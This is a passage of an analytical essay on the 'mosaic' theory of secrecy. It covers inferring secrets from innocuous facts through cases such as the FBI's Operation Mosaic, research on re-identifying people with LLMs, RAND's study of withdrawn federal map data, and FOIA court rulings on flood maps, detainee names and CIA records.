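Morland had the main idea right, with far less training than the Livermore physicists, but an idea is much less than a design. Together, the two results suggest that the expertise an adversary needs depends on how detailed a secret it wants. The case also shows that trying to suppress a mosaic can complete it. Morland's article was one amateur's theory until the government told a federal court that it contained real secrets, which gave foreign scientists reason to take it seriously.

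Neither Morland nor the Livermore physicists worked for a foreign power, but states do infer secrets from indirect evidence. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that Britain learned the key to the hydrogen bomb by analysing debris from a Soviet test in 1955. If that is right, it is a better example of premise 2 than either American case, since a government wanted the answer, had the specialists to find it and went on to build the weapon. But the analysis took a national weapons programme, and the United States, an ally, had supplied the debris.

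### The FBI tests its own releases

The most direct evidence about freedom-of-information releases is also the thinnest. In the late 1970s or early 1980s, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran a test called Operation Mosaic, using documents it had already released under the Freedom of Information Act. According to a request posted on MuckRock as *Operation Mosaic*, the test showed that innocuous facts could be combined to reveal protected ones, such as an informant's identity. William Webster, the FBI's director, described the test in a 1982 article and warned that a requester could combine one release with another, or with "personal knowledge".

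The second possibility is more worrying. Suppose a gangster obtains the FBI's file on himself, with the informants' names removed. One page reports what was said at a dinner, and he remembers that only two other people were there. He needs no training to conclude that one of them was the informant, and he has a strong motive to work it out. Webster thought the effect was perhaps greatest in the FBI's work on organised crime and foreign counterintelligence, where the people requesting files might well have been present at the events described.

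Operation Mosaic is hard to use as a measurement, however. The public descriptions don't give the number of documents, informants identified or wrong guesses. They also don't explain who combined the facts, which matters because an FBI agent who already knows the informant's name will find the clues to it much more easily than an outsider who has to choose between six suspects. The FBI also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for more protection from FOIA at the time.

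Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has filed many FOIA requests about the FBI, tried to get the records, but the FBI found none it considered relevant. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the FBI had not explained itself well enough (*Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, FindLaw). An internal search slip had marked 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one request. The FBI later said these were either irrelevant or destroyed, in some cases without specifying which. It had also dismissed three files from a separate search for "Operation Mosaic" as containing "counterintelligence and organized crime information". Shapiro pointed out that Webster had named those same two fields. The court agreed that the FBI needed to explain this more fully and sent the case back.

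Shapiro had in effect made a small mosaic by combining the director's old article with the FBI's description of the three files. Each looked harmless alone, but together they suggested that the FBI had dismissed the files too quickly. The inference was enough to win an appeal, which did not require proving it true. Lawfare reported that in a separate case brought by Shapiro and others, a district judge had already ruled in 2017 that the FBI could withhold search slips case by case when a savvy requester could use them to build a mosaic.

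### Matching people across datasets

Researchers have much better measurements of a simpler kind of assembly, working out who an anonymous record describes. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, obtained hospital records from which a Massachusetts agency had removed the names. She bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and matched the two by birth date, sex and postcode. Only one voter matched the record of the state's governor, William Weld. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight film ratings with approximate dates could single out 99% of the subscribers in a dataset Netflix had released, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

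Both attacks needed data in tables and someone who could program. Language models can work from ordinary text, and using them takes much less programming skill. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as human labelling and took 1/240 of the time.

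For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of people on Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their real identities, and removed the direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then tried to name each person from what was left. It correctly named about two-thirds of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost roughly $1 to $4.

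The same team also tested matching profiles across two collections of text without searching the web. A model first extracted clues from each profile, such as a job or a home town. A search by similarity of meaning then found likely matches, and a model compared the best candidates and rejected the weak ones. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, the system found up to 68% of the true pairs, while the best older method found almost none.

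These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people, because someone who once linked a forum account to their real name may have been less guarded there than others. But the models used are already out of date, and their successors are better at long searches. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) found a similar weakness in interviews with scientists that Anthropic had tried to anonymise before publishing. Using ordinary AI tools with web search, Li linked six of the 24 interviews that seemed promising to particular scientific works, and so to their authors.

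All these tests concern people, and it's easier to identify a person than to discover a military secret. There is a list of candidates, the candidates leave a lot of text behind, and a searcher who finds the right one can usually tell. This applies to the informants in the FBI's files as well as the Hacker News users. A weapon design is harder to find because there is no list of possible designs to search, and the only conclusive check may be to build one. So the measurements support premise 2 strongly for names and associations, and less directly for technical facts. They also change who the adversary might be, because searching for a thousand strangers at $4 each costs $4,000, while a detective who needs several hours per person won't investigate that many on the chance that one is interesting.

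### Working out what is left

Official denials can also be pieces of a mosaic. If a secret must be one of five things and officials rule out four, they have revealed the secret without naming it. A series of statements about encryption in late 2026 shows the early stages of this process.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards, meant to withstand future quantum computers, and some of these rely on structures called lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research on attacking lattice cryptography. Over the next five days, governments and companies made several statements about a discovery they would not describe:

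- On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". This ruled out a problem confined to systems that nobody had deployed.
- The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods. It did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out, so the advice ruled nothing out.
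- Eight technology companies backed the move to the new standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They named no algorithm and ruled nothing out.
- On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms other than those in Anthropic's research. This ruled out the lattice research and a false alarm. Whitehouse would not say whether quantum computers were involved, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
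- NIST said on the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But this seemed to refer to the published lattice research, as Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted. It did not clearly rule out a private discovery that affected them.
- On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which had always existed. This ruled out programming errors and recent tampering. They also said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which settled what NIST had left open.

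Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Anyone who read all the statements could therefore work out only that some encryption now in use, outside the new standards, has a mathematical weakness. Working that out took patience but no expertise. Some outsiders also guessed at particular algorithms. Their guesses aren't evidence that assembling scattered facts works, because nobody who knows the answer has publicly confirmed or denied them, and some of the guessers may have had private information.

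The officials and companies had good reason to reveal as much as they did. They wanted organisations to adopt the new standards quickly, and few would do so if they wondered whether the new standards were the broken ones. Soghoian argued that they still revealed too little, because people who don't know what is wrong may panic and upgrade in a hurry, which costs more and can take important systems offline.

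The episode is also evidence about whether adversaries will wait for the missing pieces. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later. The agency has a motive to say this, because it wants people to upgrade their encryption, but storing messages is cheap and the strategy makes sense for any state that expects to have better tools.

### When assembly gets cheaper

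As AI makes it easier to combine facts, more adversaries can try, which strengthens premise 2. But AI also makes it easier to work around a gap, so withholding any one item may achieve less. It therefore doesn't necessarily follow that governments should withhold more.

Suppose there are *n* independent ways to work out a secret, and a given adversary has a probability *p* of succeeding by each. The chance that at least one works is

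1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If withholding an item closes one of these routes, it lowers the adversary's chance of success by

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is the chance that the closed route would have worked and all the others would have failed. The table shows how that chance changes as assembly gets easier, for a secret with five routes and for a secret with only one.

| Chance of success by each route | Chance of learning the secret, all five routes open | With one route closed | Reduction | Reduction if there was only one route |
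|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 8.2 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 99.97% | 99.84% | 0.13 points | 80 points |

Withholding one item does little when assembly is very hard, because the adversary would probably have failed anyway. It helps most when assembly is moderately hard. When each route is likely to work, closing one hardly matters. If each of the five routes has an 80% chance of working, closing four still leaves the adversary with an 80% chance. Real routes are rarely independent, though, and several may depend on the same fact. Withholding that fact closes all of those routes, which is another case of the keystone principle.

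Better tools make it more important to protect a fact that has no substitute, such as the one detail in an FBI file that distinguishes an informant from the other people at a dinner, but less useful to hide one of many clues to the same conclusion. To tell which kind of record it has, an agency has to look for other ways to learn the same thing, as researchers did when they studied federal map data after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Showing that adversaries are clever doesn't help, since that is true in both cases.

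## Whether withholding one record makes a difference

After the September 11 attacks, US agencies took maps and facility data off their websites and removed some from public libraries. They worked quickly and with little guidance from above, so they had no consistent way to check whether an attacker could find the same facts elsewhere. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for American forces and intelligence officers, asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to study the problem. RAND's 2004 report, *Mapping the Risks*, gives figures for premise 3.

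### 629 datasets

RAND analysts worked through hypothetical attacks on an infrastructure site, a military base and a large public gathering to see what information each would require. They found that attackers choosing a target need to know roughly what it is and where, and that such facts are abundant. To plan the attack, they also need current details such as the internal layout and the guards' routines. Agencies and companies seldom publish these, so an attacker is more likely to watch the place or talk to people who work there. An attacker who can't get the details can also switch to another target or method, so few facts are indispensable.

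A second group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that released geospatial information, meaning anything tied to a place, from a street address to a satellite image. From these sources they picked 629 datasets that seemed likely to contain sensitive facts about important sites. If a source offered several images, for example, they took the sharpest.

RAND's map specialists first went through the datasets without considering what attackers need. The targeting specialists then judged how useful each dataset would be, and the two groups worked together to look for other sources of the same information.

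| RAND's judgement | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The fall from 493 to 36 is relevant to premise 4. People who knew the data well but hadn't yet considered what attackers need picked out nearly fourteen times as many datasets as the targeting specialists did. An agency that leaves the decision to its map managers can expect a similar result.

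The fall from 36 to 4 is relevant to premise 3 because, for 32 of the 36 useful datasets, RAND found enough other sources that withholding the federal one would probably have achieved little. For example, a federal website gave the position of the Houchin oil platform, about four miles off the California coast, and the depth of the water. A county map also showed the position, as did commercial nautical charts, because boats need to avoid the platform. RAND also found a magazine article on diving conditions there and an episode of *The X-Files*, set on the platform, that showed parts of it the federal website did not.

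RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn or taken offline since the attacks. These included all four of the useful and scarce datasets, so withdrawing those might have mattered. The other 35 all ranked below medium on RAND's combined scale of usefulness and scarcity, so withdrawing them probably didn't matter.

Even the rankings of the four are uncertain, because RAND ranked three of them from descriptions. Two were pipeline databases that RAND couldn't open without passwords, and the third was a set of handbooks on nuclear plants that was no longer on the web. Only the fourth, a Bureau of Reclamation database with engineering details of dams, was available in an archived version.

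RAND allowed that withdrawing the 35 may have been prudent at the time, and recommended that agencies look at them again. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion than the study supports. Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, wrote that it showed the removals were unnecessary. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, summarised the study more cautiously. They thought sensitive public data might be scarce, but did not rule out that attackers could exploit it.

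### What RAND left out

RAND's percentages are its own specialists' judgements, and no real adversary tested them. The analysts hand-picked the sample by looking for the most sensitive datasets, so the useful share of all federal map data is probably lower than 5.7%. The research ended in spring 2003, and satellite images have since become sharper and much easier to get. Attackers now have more substitutes for most facts about location, though the newer images probably help less with facts about the inside of a building.

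RAND judged each dataset separately and excluded any new information that someone might create by joining several, which is the study's most important omission for the mosaic argument. RAND accepted that attackers might join datasets, but thought that officials who feared this should identify the pieces and explain how an attacker would use them together. The demand is sensible, but the study can't show how often officials could meet it.

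Checking each dataset separately for substitutes can also mislead. Suppose two agencies publish the same plan of a power station. Each can correctly say that withdrawing its own copy would achieve nothing while the other copy is public, but withdrawing both might achieve a lot.

RAND recognized part of this difficulty: many commercial and state maps came from federal ones, so a substitute could disappear or go out of date if the federal source closed. But popular maps had already spread too widely for anyone to withdraw, and state and local governments were increasingly making their own. To count substitutes properly, an agency has to ask which ones would remain available if every agency made the same decision.

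### Gorman's map

RAND thought restrictions on location data would rarely hinder an attacker, unless the data revealed a weakness that wasn't obvious, such as a point on which much of a power grid or telephone network depended. Unlike the location of a refinery, the number of banks that share a buried cable isn't visible from the road.

Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University in Virginia, mapped this kind of information for his dissertation. He plotted the industries of the American economy and the fibre-optic network that connected them, using only public websites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in The Washington Post's *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* that Gorman's professor had called the work "tedious and unimportant", but that since the attacks companies had wanted to seize it and government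 officials had wanted to suppress it. Some security experts wanted it burned or classified. Gorman responded by asking whether he had to redo his PhD, according to Techdirt's *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (2003).

The case is strong evidence for premise 1, because the map worried people whom the websites behind it had not. Its bearing on premise 3 is less clear. Withholding any one of Gorman's sources would probably have done little, because other sites carried similar facts. RAND's list of non-federal sources, for example, includes a computer enthusiast's maps of the main internet backbones. But the finished map had no ready substitute, and making another would have meant repeating much of the work of a doctorate. Quist would have counted that work as substantive value added by the compiler.

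So there was a better case for protecting the map than for protecting the public sources behind it. But that case depends on attackers wanting the best target, and RAND found no compelling evidence that they try to choose one. An attacker willing to cut any important cable wouldn't need the dissertation's map. The publicity also weakened the case for secrecy, because a front-page story reported that a student could make such a map from public sources.

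The radio station WNYC asked whether the map should be public like other research or kept secret. A third option was to show it to the companies that owned the cables. Keeping the map secret would only delay an attacker, and the delay would be most useful if the companies used that time to build a second route around the worst choke points.

### Flood maps and the people below the dam

An inundation map shows the land that would flood if a dam failed. Some maps, such as those described in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section* (2014), also show how many people are in each area and when the water would arrive and peak.

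Someone choosing a dam to attack could use a set of these maps to compare how many people each failure would endanger. The maps don't show how to break a dam, which is scarcer information. Someone who lives below a dam can use the same maps to learn whether their house would flood and how long they would have to get out, and then plan a route or move.

Withholding the map probably harms residents more than it hinders a determined attacker. An attacker can see from an atlas that a large reservoir above a city is more dangerous than one above a desert, and an engineer could estimate the flood more closely from public elevation data. Residents could get the same estimate, but hardly any will hire an engineer to find out whether they are at risk.

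After the attacks, the Army Corps of Engineers nevertheless adopted a policy against releasing any flood maps. A spokesman told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the Corps' Nashville office at first refused a request on that basis. A blanket policy like this doesn't let officials consider what a particular map adds.

#### Living Rivers

In September 2001, the environmental group Living Rivers asked the Bureau of Reclamation for its maps of the areas below the Hoover and Glen Canyon dams on the Colorado River. The group hoped to show that some dams were too dangerous to keep. The Bureau refused, and Living Rivers sued under FOIA.

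The Bureau relied on Exemption 7, which protects records compiled for law enforcement if their release could do one of six kinds of harm. The last of these, in clause 7(F), is danger to someone's life or physical safety. In *Living Rivers, Inc. v. US Bureau of Reclamation*, federal district judge Campbell (2003) accepted that the maps could help terrorists choose a target and so could endanger the people downstream, which became a reason to withhold the maps even from those people.

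Pack argued the following year in *FOIA Frustration* that the Bush administration was stretching the law-enforcement and national-security exemptions well beyond their purpose, and that courts should order release unless a record clearly fits one of them. Flood maps don't fit either exemption well, because engineers make them mainly so that officials can warn and evacuate people, and a dam can fail without anyone committing a crime.

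#### Milner removes the easier exemption

Many agencies could refuse more easily under Exemption 2, which covers an agency's internal personnel rules and practices. Since 1981, some courts had also let agencies use it to withhold other internal records that might help people break the law. The Navy used it this way to deny a request for maps from Glen Milner, who lived on Puget Sound in Washington State. Like the flood maps, these showed a danger to people living nearby, in this case how far the effects of an explosion at a naval munitions depot there would reach.

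In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters, such as hiring and employee relations. It acknowledged that the Navy might have good reasons for secrecy, but said it would have to use another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. Agencies that had relied on the broad reading now had to classify their infrastructure records, find a statute that protected them, or argue that they were law-enforcement records.

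#### PEER and the Rio Grande dams

The US Section of the International Boundary and Water Commission runs the Amistad and Falcon dams jointly with Mexico. It refused a request from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, for emergency plans, inundation maps and an expert report on Amistad's structural problems. It first cited Exemption 2 for some of these records, but after *Milner* it turned to Exemption 7, the law-enforcement exemption.

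People downstream had reason to want the records. According to PEER, the agency had rated Falcon in "urgent" need of repair and Amistad, which had sinkholes, in "high priority" need. The U.S. Section argued in its brief that releasing the maps could endanger those people. In *Reply Brief of Appellant*, Dinerstein (2013) replied for PEER that the agency hadn't shown that the plans and maps were law-enforcement records.

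The D.C. Circuit sided with the agency in 2014. It found that the plans and maps easily met Exemption 7's threshold because law enforcement includes preventing attacks as well as investigating them (Justia, *Public Employees. v. U.S. Section, Intl. Boundary & Water Comm'n*, 2014). It also accepted that releasing the maps could endanger people. The agency kept more than 75 maps secret, according to PEER's *Ruling Vastly Expands Official Secrecy on Infrastructure*. PEER warned that the ruling would let agencies hide information about chemical spills too. That is plausible because many public-safety records describe places that somebody might attack.

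Exemption 7(F) does not require an agency to show that the attacker lacks another source, or that secrecy would protect more people than it leaves uninformed. An agency can therefore win without establishing premise 3 or premise 5. RAND had included an inundation map of a Los Angeles dam among its case studies because Interior Department officials were worried about such maps, but the map was not among the four datasets that RAND judged both useful and scarce. This suggests that a court should ask whether an attacker has other sources, though it doesn't prove that the Rio Grande maps were harmless.

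The expert report on where Amistad Dam is weak comes closer to what an attacker needs for planning, and there may be no other source for it. A local newspaper had also asked for the report and failed to get it, according to the earlier ruling on Justia. But the agency withheld it under Exemption 5, which protects internal government memos, and the D.C. Circuit sent the Exemption 5 question back to the district court to find out whether Mexican officials had helped write the report. The answer would settle whether the report counted as an internal memo, but not whether releasing it would be dangerous.

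Governments can inform residents without publishing every map. The Environmental Protection Agency kept companies' worst-case estimates for chemical accidents off the internet but let people read them in its reading rooms. The same arrangement would suit flood maps, because a resident needs the map for one valley, while an attacker comparing dams needs dozens. It would be less effective against an attacker who had already chosen a dam, but that person has less use for the map.

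#### Lists of public places

Congress has protected some nuclear, aviation and electric-grid information by statute, so agencies can withhold it without calling it a law-enforcement record. The rules differ in how they treat facts that are already public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects site drawings and maps that show security features "not easily discernible by members of the public", which excludes what a passer-by can easily see. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protects engineering and design details that could help an attacker, if the information "does not simply give the general location" of the infrastructure. The Transportation Security Administration goes further and protects "any list identifying systems or assets" so vital that losing them would cripple transport security. Its rule applies to a list that a federal transport or security department prepared, or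 that a state submitted to one, even if every airport on it appears in an atlas. The best defence of this rule is that the government's choice of airports is new information. But an official can apply the rule without identifying the additional relationship that section 1.7(e) requires for classified compilations.

### The substitute-source test

An agency can test premise 3 by asking three questions about the record it wants to withhold:

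1. Is there a substitute source?
2. How much would it cost the adversary to use it?
3. How long would withholding the record delay the adversary?

A substitute for the withheld record can be another copy, a different fact that supports the same conclusion, or what an adversary can see by walking around the building. It has to be good enough for the adversary's purpose, and a ten-year-old plan of a control room may not be. It also has to remain available if other agencies adopt the same withholding policy.

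Gathering information in person can also expose an attacker to getting caught. A guard may notice someone who photographs the fence every morning, but nobody is likely to notice someone downloading a site plan at home. RAND found that most American sites are open to the public or visible from outside, so this risk is usually small. It is larger at the few sites that are closed and hard to see into, where a published plan would save an attacker much more trouble.

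How much a delay helps depends on how long the fact will stay dangerous. If a plant's backup power is off for three days and an outsider would need a week to discover this by watching, withholding the repair notice protects the plant, because the power will be back before the outsider finds out. If an inundation map would save an attacker's engineer three weeks of work, withholding it achieves very little unless the attack is already under way, because the valley will have the same shape for decades after that three-week delay. RAND similarly thought that the information worth protecting included temporary faults and security gaps that the owner could soon close.

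The answers also depend on the adversary. A few days of an engineer's time might be beyond a lone attacker but easy for a government to arrange. Withholding a record stops only those who could carry out the attack but couldn't obtain a substitute for the record, and for some records there may be hardly anyone in that position. For example, a group with the skill and explosives to breach a large dam can probably also work out which way the water will run.

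## How American courts review mosaic claims

Under FOIA, a judge can ask an agency all three of those questions. In security cases, though, judges usually accept an official's account of the harm if it sounds plausible. The holder of the information therefore decides, in effect, whether to withhold it, as recommended in premise 4. Whether this is wise depends on what the holder knows that a judge can't find out and how carefully the holder uses that knowledge.

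### From the refusal to the ruling

If a reporter sues an agency for refusing to release records about embassy security, the case will almost certainly not go to trial. Each side asks for summary judgment, which is a ruling on the written evidence alone. Judges rarely let requesters question officials or demand further documents, so the agency's affidavit is most of the evidence.

Along with the affidavit, the agency files an index of what it withheld, called a Vaughn index after the 1973 case that introduced it. The index lists the records or passages and gives an exemption for each, so that the reporter can dispute the refusal without having read them. Agencies often use codes to shorten the work. The CIA's codes in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Agee v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1981) included one for circumstantial information that could identify a source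 "in combination with other information". Philip Agee was a former CIA officer who had published the names of CIA personnel, so the agency's fear was reasonable. But a judge can't learn from such a code what the other information is or who has it.

An index can also hide mistakes. In 1981 The Washington Post asked DoD for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, so the court took the rare step of appointing a special master, an outsider who examines evidence on a judge's behalf. Seven years into the case, the master read a sample and questioned some of the refusals. DoD then reviewed the documents again and released many, including the text of an Associated Press news report. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin 2020) points out that neither the affidavits nor the index had revealed what that document was.

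Courts next consider segregability, or whether the agency can release part of a record and withhold the rest. This fits the mosaic argument better than agencies sometimes suggest. As with the three facts about the lorry, withholding one item may be enough, and the agency should then release the others. An agency that withholds everything needs to explain why withholding one item wouldn't be enough.

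The judge can check some of this by reading the records in private. According to *Exemption 1*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a judge needs only a sense of unease to do so, not evidence of bad faith, and judges are more willing when there are few documents. Private reading would have exposed the news report at once. It is less useful against a mosaic claim, because the agency already admits that the record looks harmless, so the judge also needs to see the other pieces.

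An agency can support a mosaic claim with a secret affidavit, which the requester never reads. Appeals judges in Washington generally disfavour such affidavits because the opposing side can't criticise them. A judge who accepts one must explain why and make as much of it public as possible.

Finally, the judge applies a legal standard. FOIA calls for fresh review, which Congress strengthened in 1974, but judges have turned the "substantial weight" they give to affidavits into a test that an agency can pass fairly easily. The affidavit must be reasonably specific and plausible, with no sign of bad faith and no evidence contradicting it. A requester who can't see the records or question the officials seldom has such evidence.

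Changes to the executive order's wording have had little effect on how courts review mosaic claims. An earlier order covered information that could cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information". The Obama administration's order dropped those words, but Perlin found that courts still accept mosaic claims under it. Their acceptance is defensible because the marginal harm from a disclosure always depends on other information.

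### Lawyers' bills and university names

Morton Halperin, a former official of the National Security Council, lost the 1978 case over the titles of presidential memoranda. He had also asked the CIA for its agreements, bills and correspondence with private lawyers since 17 June 1972, the day of the Watergate break-in. *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* records that the CIA released its standard contract for classified work and the documents about unclassified legal work, but withheld the names of lawyers who had worked on covert or classified matters and the details of that work.

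The CIA feared that foreign agents would watch or approach the lawyers and so find the other people and places involved in an operation. It also argued that an analyst could estimate the size of an operation from the legal bill. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit upheld the CIA's refusal under Exemption 3, because a statute required the agency to protect its sources and methods. The court compared an item of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which might help someone place other pieces even if it had no obvious importance. It also held that once an agency's statements are reasonably specific, a judge should not inquire in detail into whether to agree with them.

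The mosaic argument is stronger for withholding the lawyers' names than for withholding their fees. A foreign intelligence service could follow a lawyer whose name it knew, and it is hard to see where else it would get the name. A fee reveals much less, since a small operation can lead to an expensive lawsuit. The judges could have noticed this difference without any training in intelligence, but the standard they announced gave them no reason to look for it.

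The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the jigsaw reasoning five years later, in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a programme of research into brainwashing and interrogation that the CIA financed from 1953 to 1966. Some researchers gave people drugs such as LSD without their knowledge. In 1977 John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, asked for the grant proposals and contracts and for the names of the researchers and their institutions. The CIA released the proposals and contracts with the names removed, and later named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and of all the individual researchers.

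The Court held that the researchers' names were protected because the researchers were intelligence sources, even if the CIA could have obtained their work without promising secrecy. Withholding the institutions' names was harder to justify, since a university isn't a secret source merely because a source works there. The Department of Justice argued in its brief that the director also had to withhold "apparently innocuous information" from which a hostile intelligence service could infer who a source was.

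This is a good mosaic claim because it specifies the hidden fact and how a reader could discover it. Suppose a released proposal describes experiments on sensory deprivation in 1958. If the CIA also releases the name of the university, a reader can look up who was publishing on the subject there and may find only one person. An outsider can check each of these steps.

The Court went further than the claim required. It said that the director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he was familiar with "the whole picture" and judges were not, and that weighing the risks was his responsibility, not the judiciary's. Those statements apply equally to a claim that doesn't show its steps, and later courts have quoted them in support of such claims. The Court also had little reason to consider premise 5, because Exemption 3 leaves no room for weighing the public's interest in knowing who had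 experimented on unwitting people, although congressional committees and a presidential commission had already investigated the programme in public.

Under this approach, agencies can withhold even public documents. The Department of Justice, in its guide to Exemption 1, cites a 2017 case in which a judge let it withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions and other legal material. The judge found it reasonable that the printouts could reveal something about national security that was not evident from the documents in isolation. Anyone with a subscription could read the same pages, but only the government knew which ones its lawyers had chosen, and that selection was itself information, like the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment.

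### The names of the detained

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government questioned more than a thousand people and detained many of them. By early November it had counted 1,182 detainees. It held more than 700 people at some point for breaking immigration law, and 74 of them were still in custody in June 2002. Prosecutors charged another 134 with federal crimes, often fraud or perjury. The government also held an undisclosed number as material witnesses, people whose evidence a grand jury might need.

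The Center for National Security Studies and other groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. They cited press reports of mistreatment and of imprisonment without good cause. The government withheld most of this information under Exemption 7(A), which covers law-enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". Its officials predicted that terrorists would intimidate detainees or cut off contact with them, plant false evidence, and use the complete list to work out how the investigation was proceeding.

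A district judge ordered the government to release the names, except those of detainees who asked it not to. The judge held that the mosaic argument applied only under Exemption 1, which covers classified records, and could not justify a blanket refusal under Exemption 7(A).

The appeals court reversed this by two votes to one. In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Sentelle (2003) wrote for the majority that deference depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption the agency cites. This meant an agency could get similar deference for a record that nobody had classified, without having to follow the executive order's rules for classification.

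The majority reasoned that terrorist groups knew where their members had been in September 2001 and could compare that with a full list of detainees to learn which places and people the government had focused on and which members it had missed. The requesters replied that a group would already know which of its members had disappeared. The majority said it had "no way of assessing that likelihood", and that official confirmation would be useful anyway. A group might not know about a member whom the government had held briefly, released and kept under surveillance. It was also less likely to know about detainees who weren't members but had met the hijackers or attended the same mosque.

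The majority also let the government withhold the lawyers' names. It reasoned that reporters would call the lawyers, compile a list of their clients and publish it, so the press would assemble the mosaic and terrorists would only have to read it.

#### Tatel's dissent

Judge David Tatel agreed that the government could probably withhold some of the information, but thought it had not shown which. James Reynolds, the Justice Department official whose affidavit mattered most, had acknowledged that some detainees turned out to have no connection to terrorism and nothing useful to tell investigators. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the names of people they had never heard of. The majority answered that such people might be acquaintances of the hijackers. Tatel replied that if so, Reynolds should have sworn to it, and that the majority had instead relied on its own guess and a newspaper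 article about one man.

Dale Watson of the FBI wrote the second affidavit for other cases, which concerned closed deportation hearings. He described the harm from making public the evidence against particular people, but nobody had requested such evidence in this case.

Tatel also considered each requested item separately. He argued that even if names, dates and places together would show the direction of the investigation, Reynolds had not explained why dates alone would. The affidavit gave no reason for withholding release dates, which would have been valuable to the public because, combined with arrest dates, they would show how long the government held each person. The list might also mislead terrorists as easily as inform them. If agents had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, a list of detainees would point to Detroit rather than Chicago.

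The government had also announced some arrests itself, giving the name, date and place for terrorism suspect José Padilla and others. Its lawyers said officials had chosen these disclosures so as not to impede the investigation. Tatel was willing to believe this, but only if an official explained it under oath, in a secret affidavit if necessary.

Tatel's proposal to name only the detainees who know nothing useful has a problem that the dissent doesn't address. A terrorist group could look for missing acquaintances who aren't on the list. Their absence would suggest that the government still finds them interesting, so the list could reveal some of what the majority wanted to protect. This problem doesn't affect his proposal to release dates without names or places, which would have let the public learn a good deal about detention while giving terrorists very little information.

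The majority accepted claims that all the detainees had access to lawyers, courts and the press. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) reported that the Justice Department's own inspector general had raised serious questions about those claims after the judges heard argument. The inspector general, who worked inside the department, could examine material that the requesters could not. Judges who defer to the government on the danger of disclosure can easily end up also accepting its account of the facts that make disclosure worthwhile.

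*Freedom of Information Act in Post-9/11 World* (2003), a law-journal article, defends greater deference to agencies in homeland security cases if they make a reasonable attempt to separate out what they can release. The condition is a good one, and by Tatel's account the government had not met it.

### Claims that failed

Courts sometimes reject mosaic claims. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice* (2005), a federal court in California ordered the department to release a compilation of information about how each US attorney's office used delayed-notice warrants, which let agents search a property and tell the owner later. The USA PATRIOT Act had authorised these warrants in 2001, so criminals could already know that agents might use them. Someone who learned that one office used them twice as often as another still wouldn't know whether agents had searched their house.

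A more revealing failure concerns the FBI's search slips, which list the files an analyst finds when somebody requests records. For some especially sensitive records, such as those about a secret informant, FOIA lets the FBI answer as though they did not exist. Ryan Shapiro, the researcher who pursued Operation Mosaic, and several other requesters asked for the slips from earlier requests. A slip could show that the FBI had found a file it told a requester did not exist. The FBI couldn't plausibly deny having a slip, because its analysts produce them routinely, and if it withheld only the slips that listed such files, each refusal would reveal that a file existed.

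To solve this problem, the FBI withheld every slip from the past 25 years that concerned a request for investigative files. In one recent year, the Justice Department used its power to treat records as non-existent in 0.23% of the requests it processed. At that rate, a requester who was refused a slip under the policy would have learned almost nothing, because the chance that the slip hid a secret file was about one in 430. If the FBI had withheld only the sensitive slips, the chance would have been 100%.

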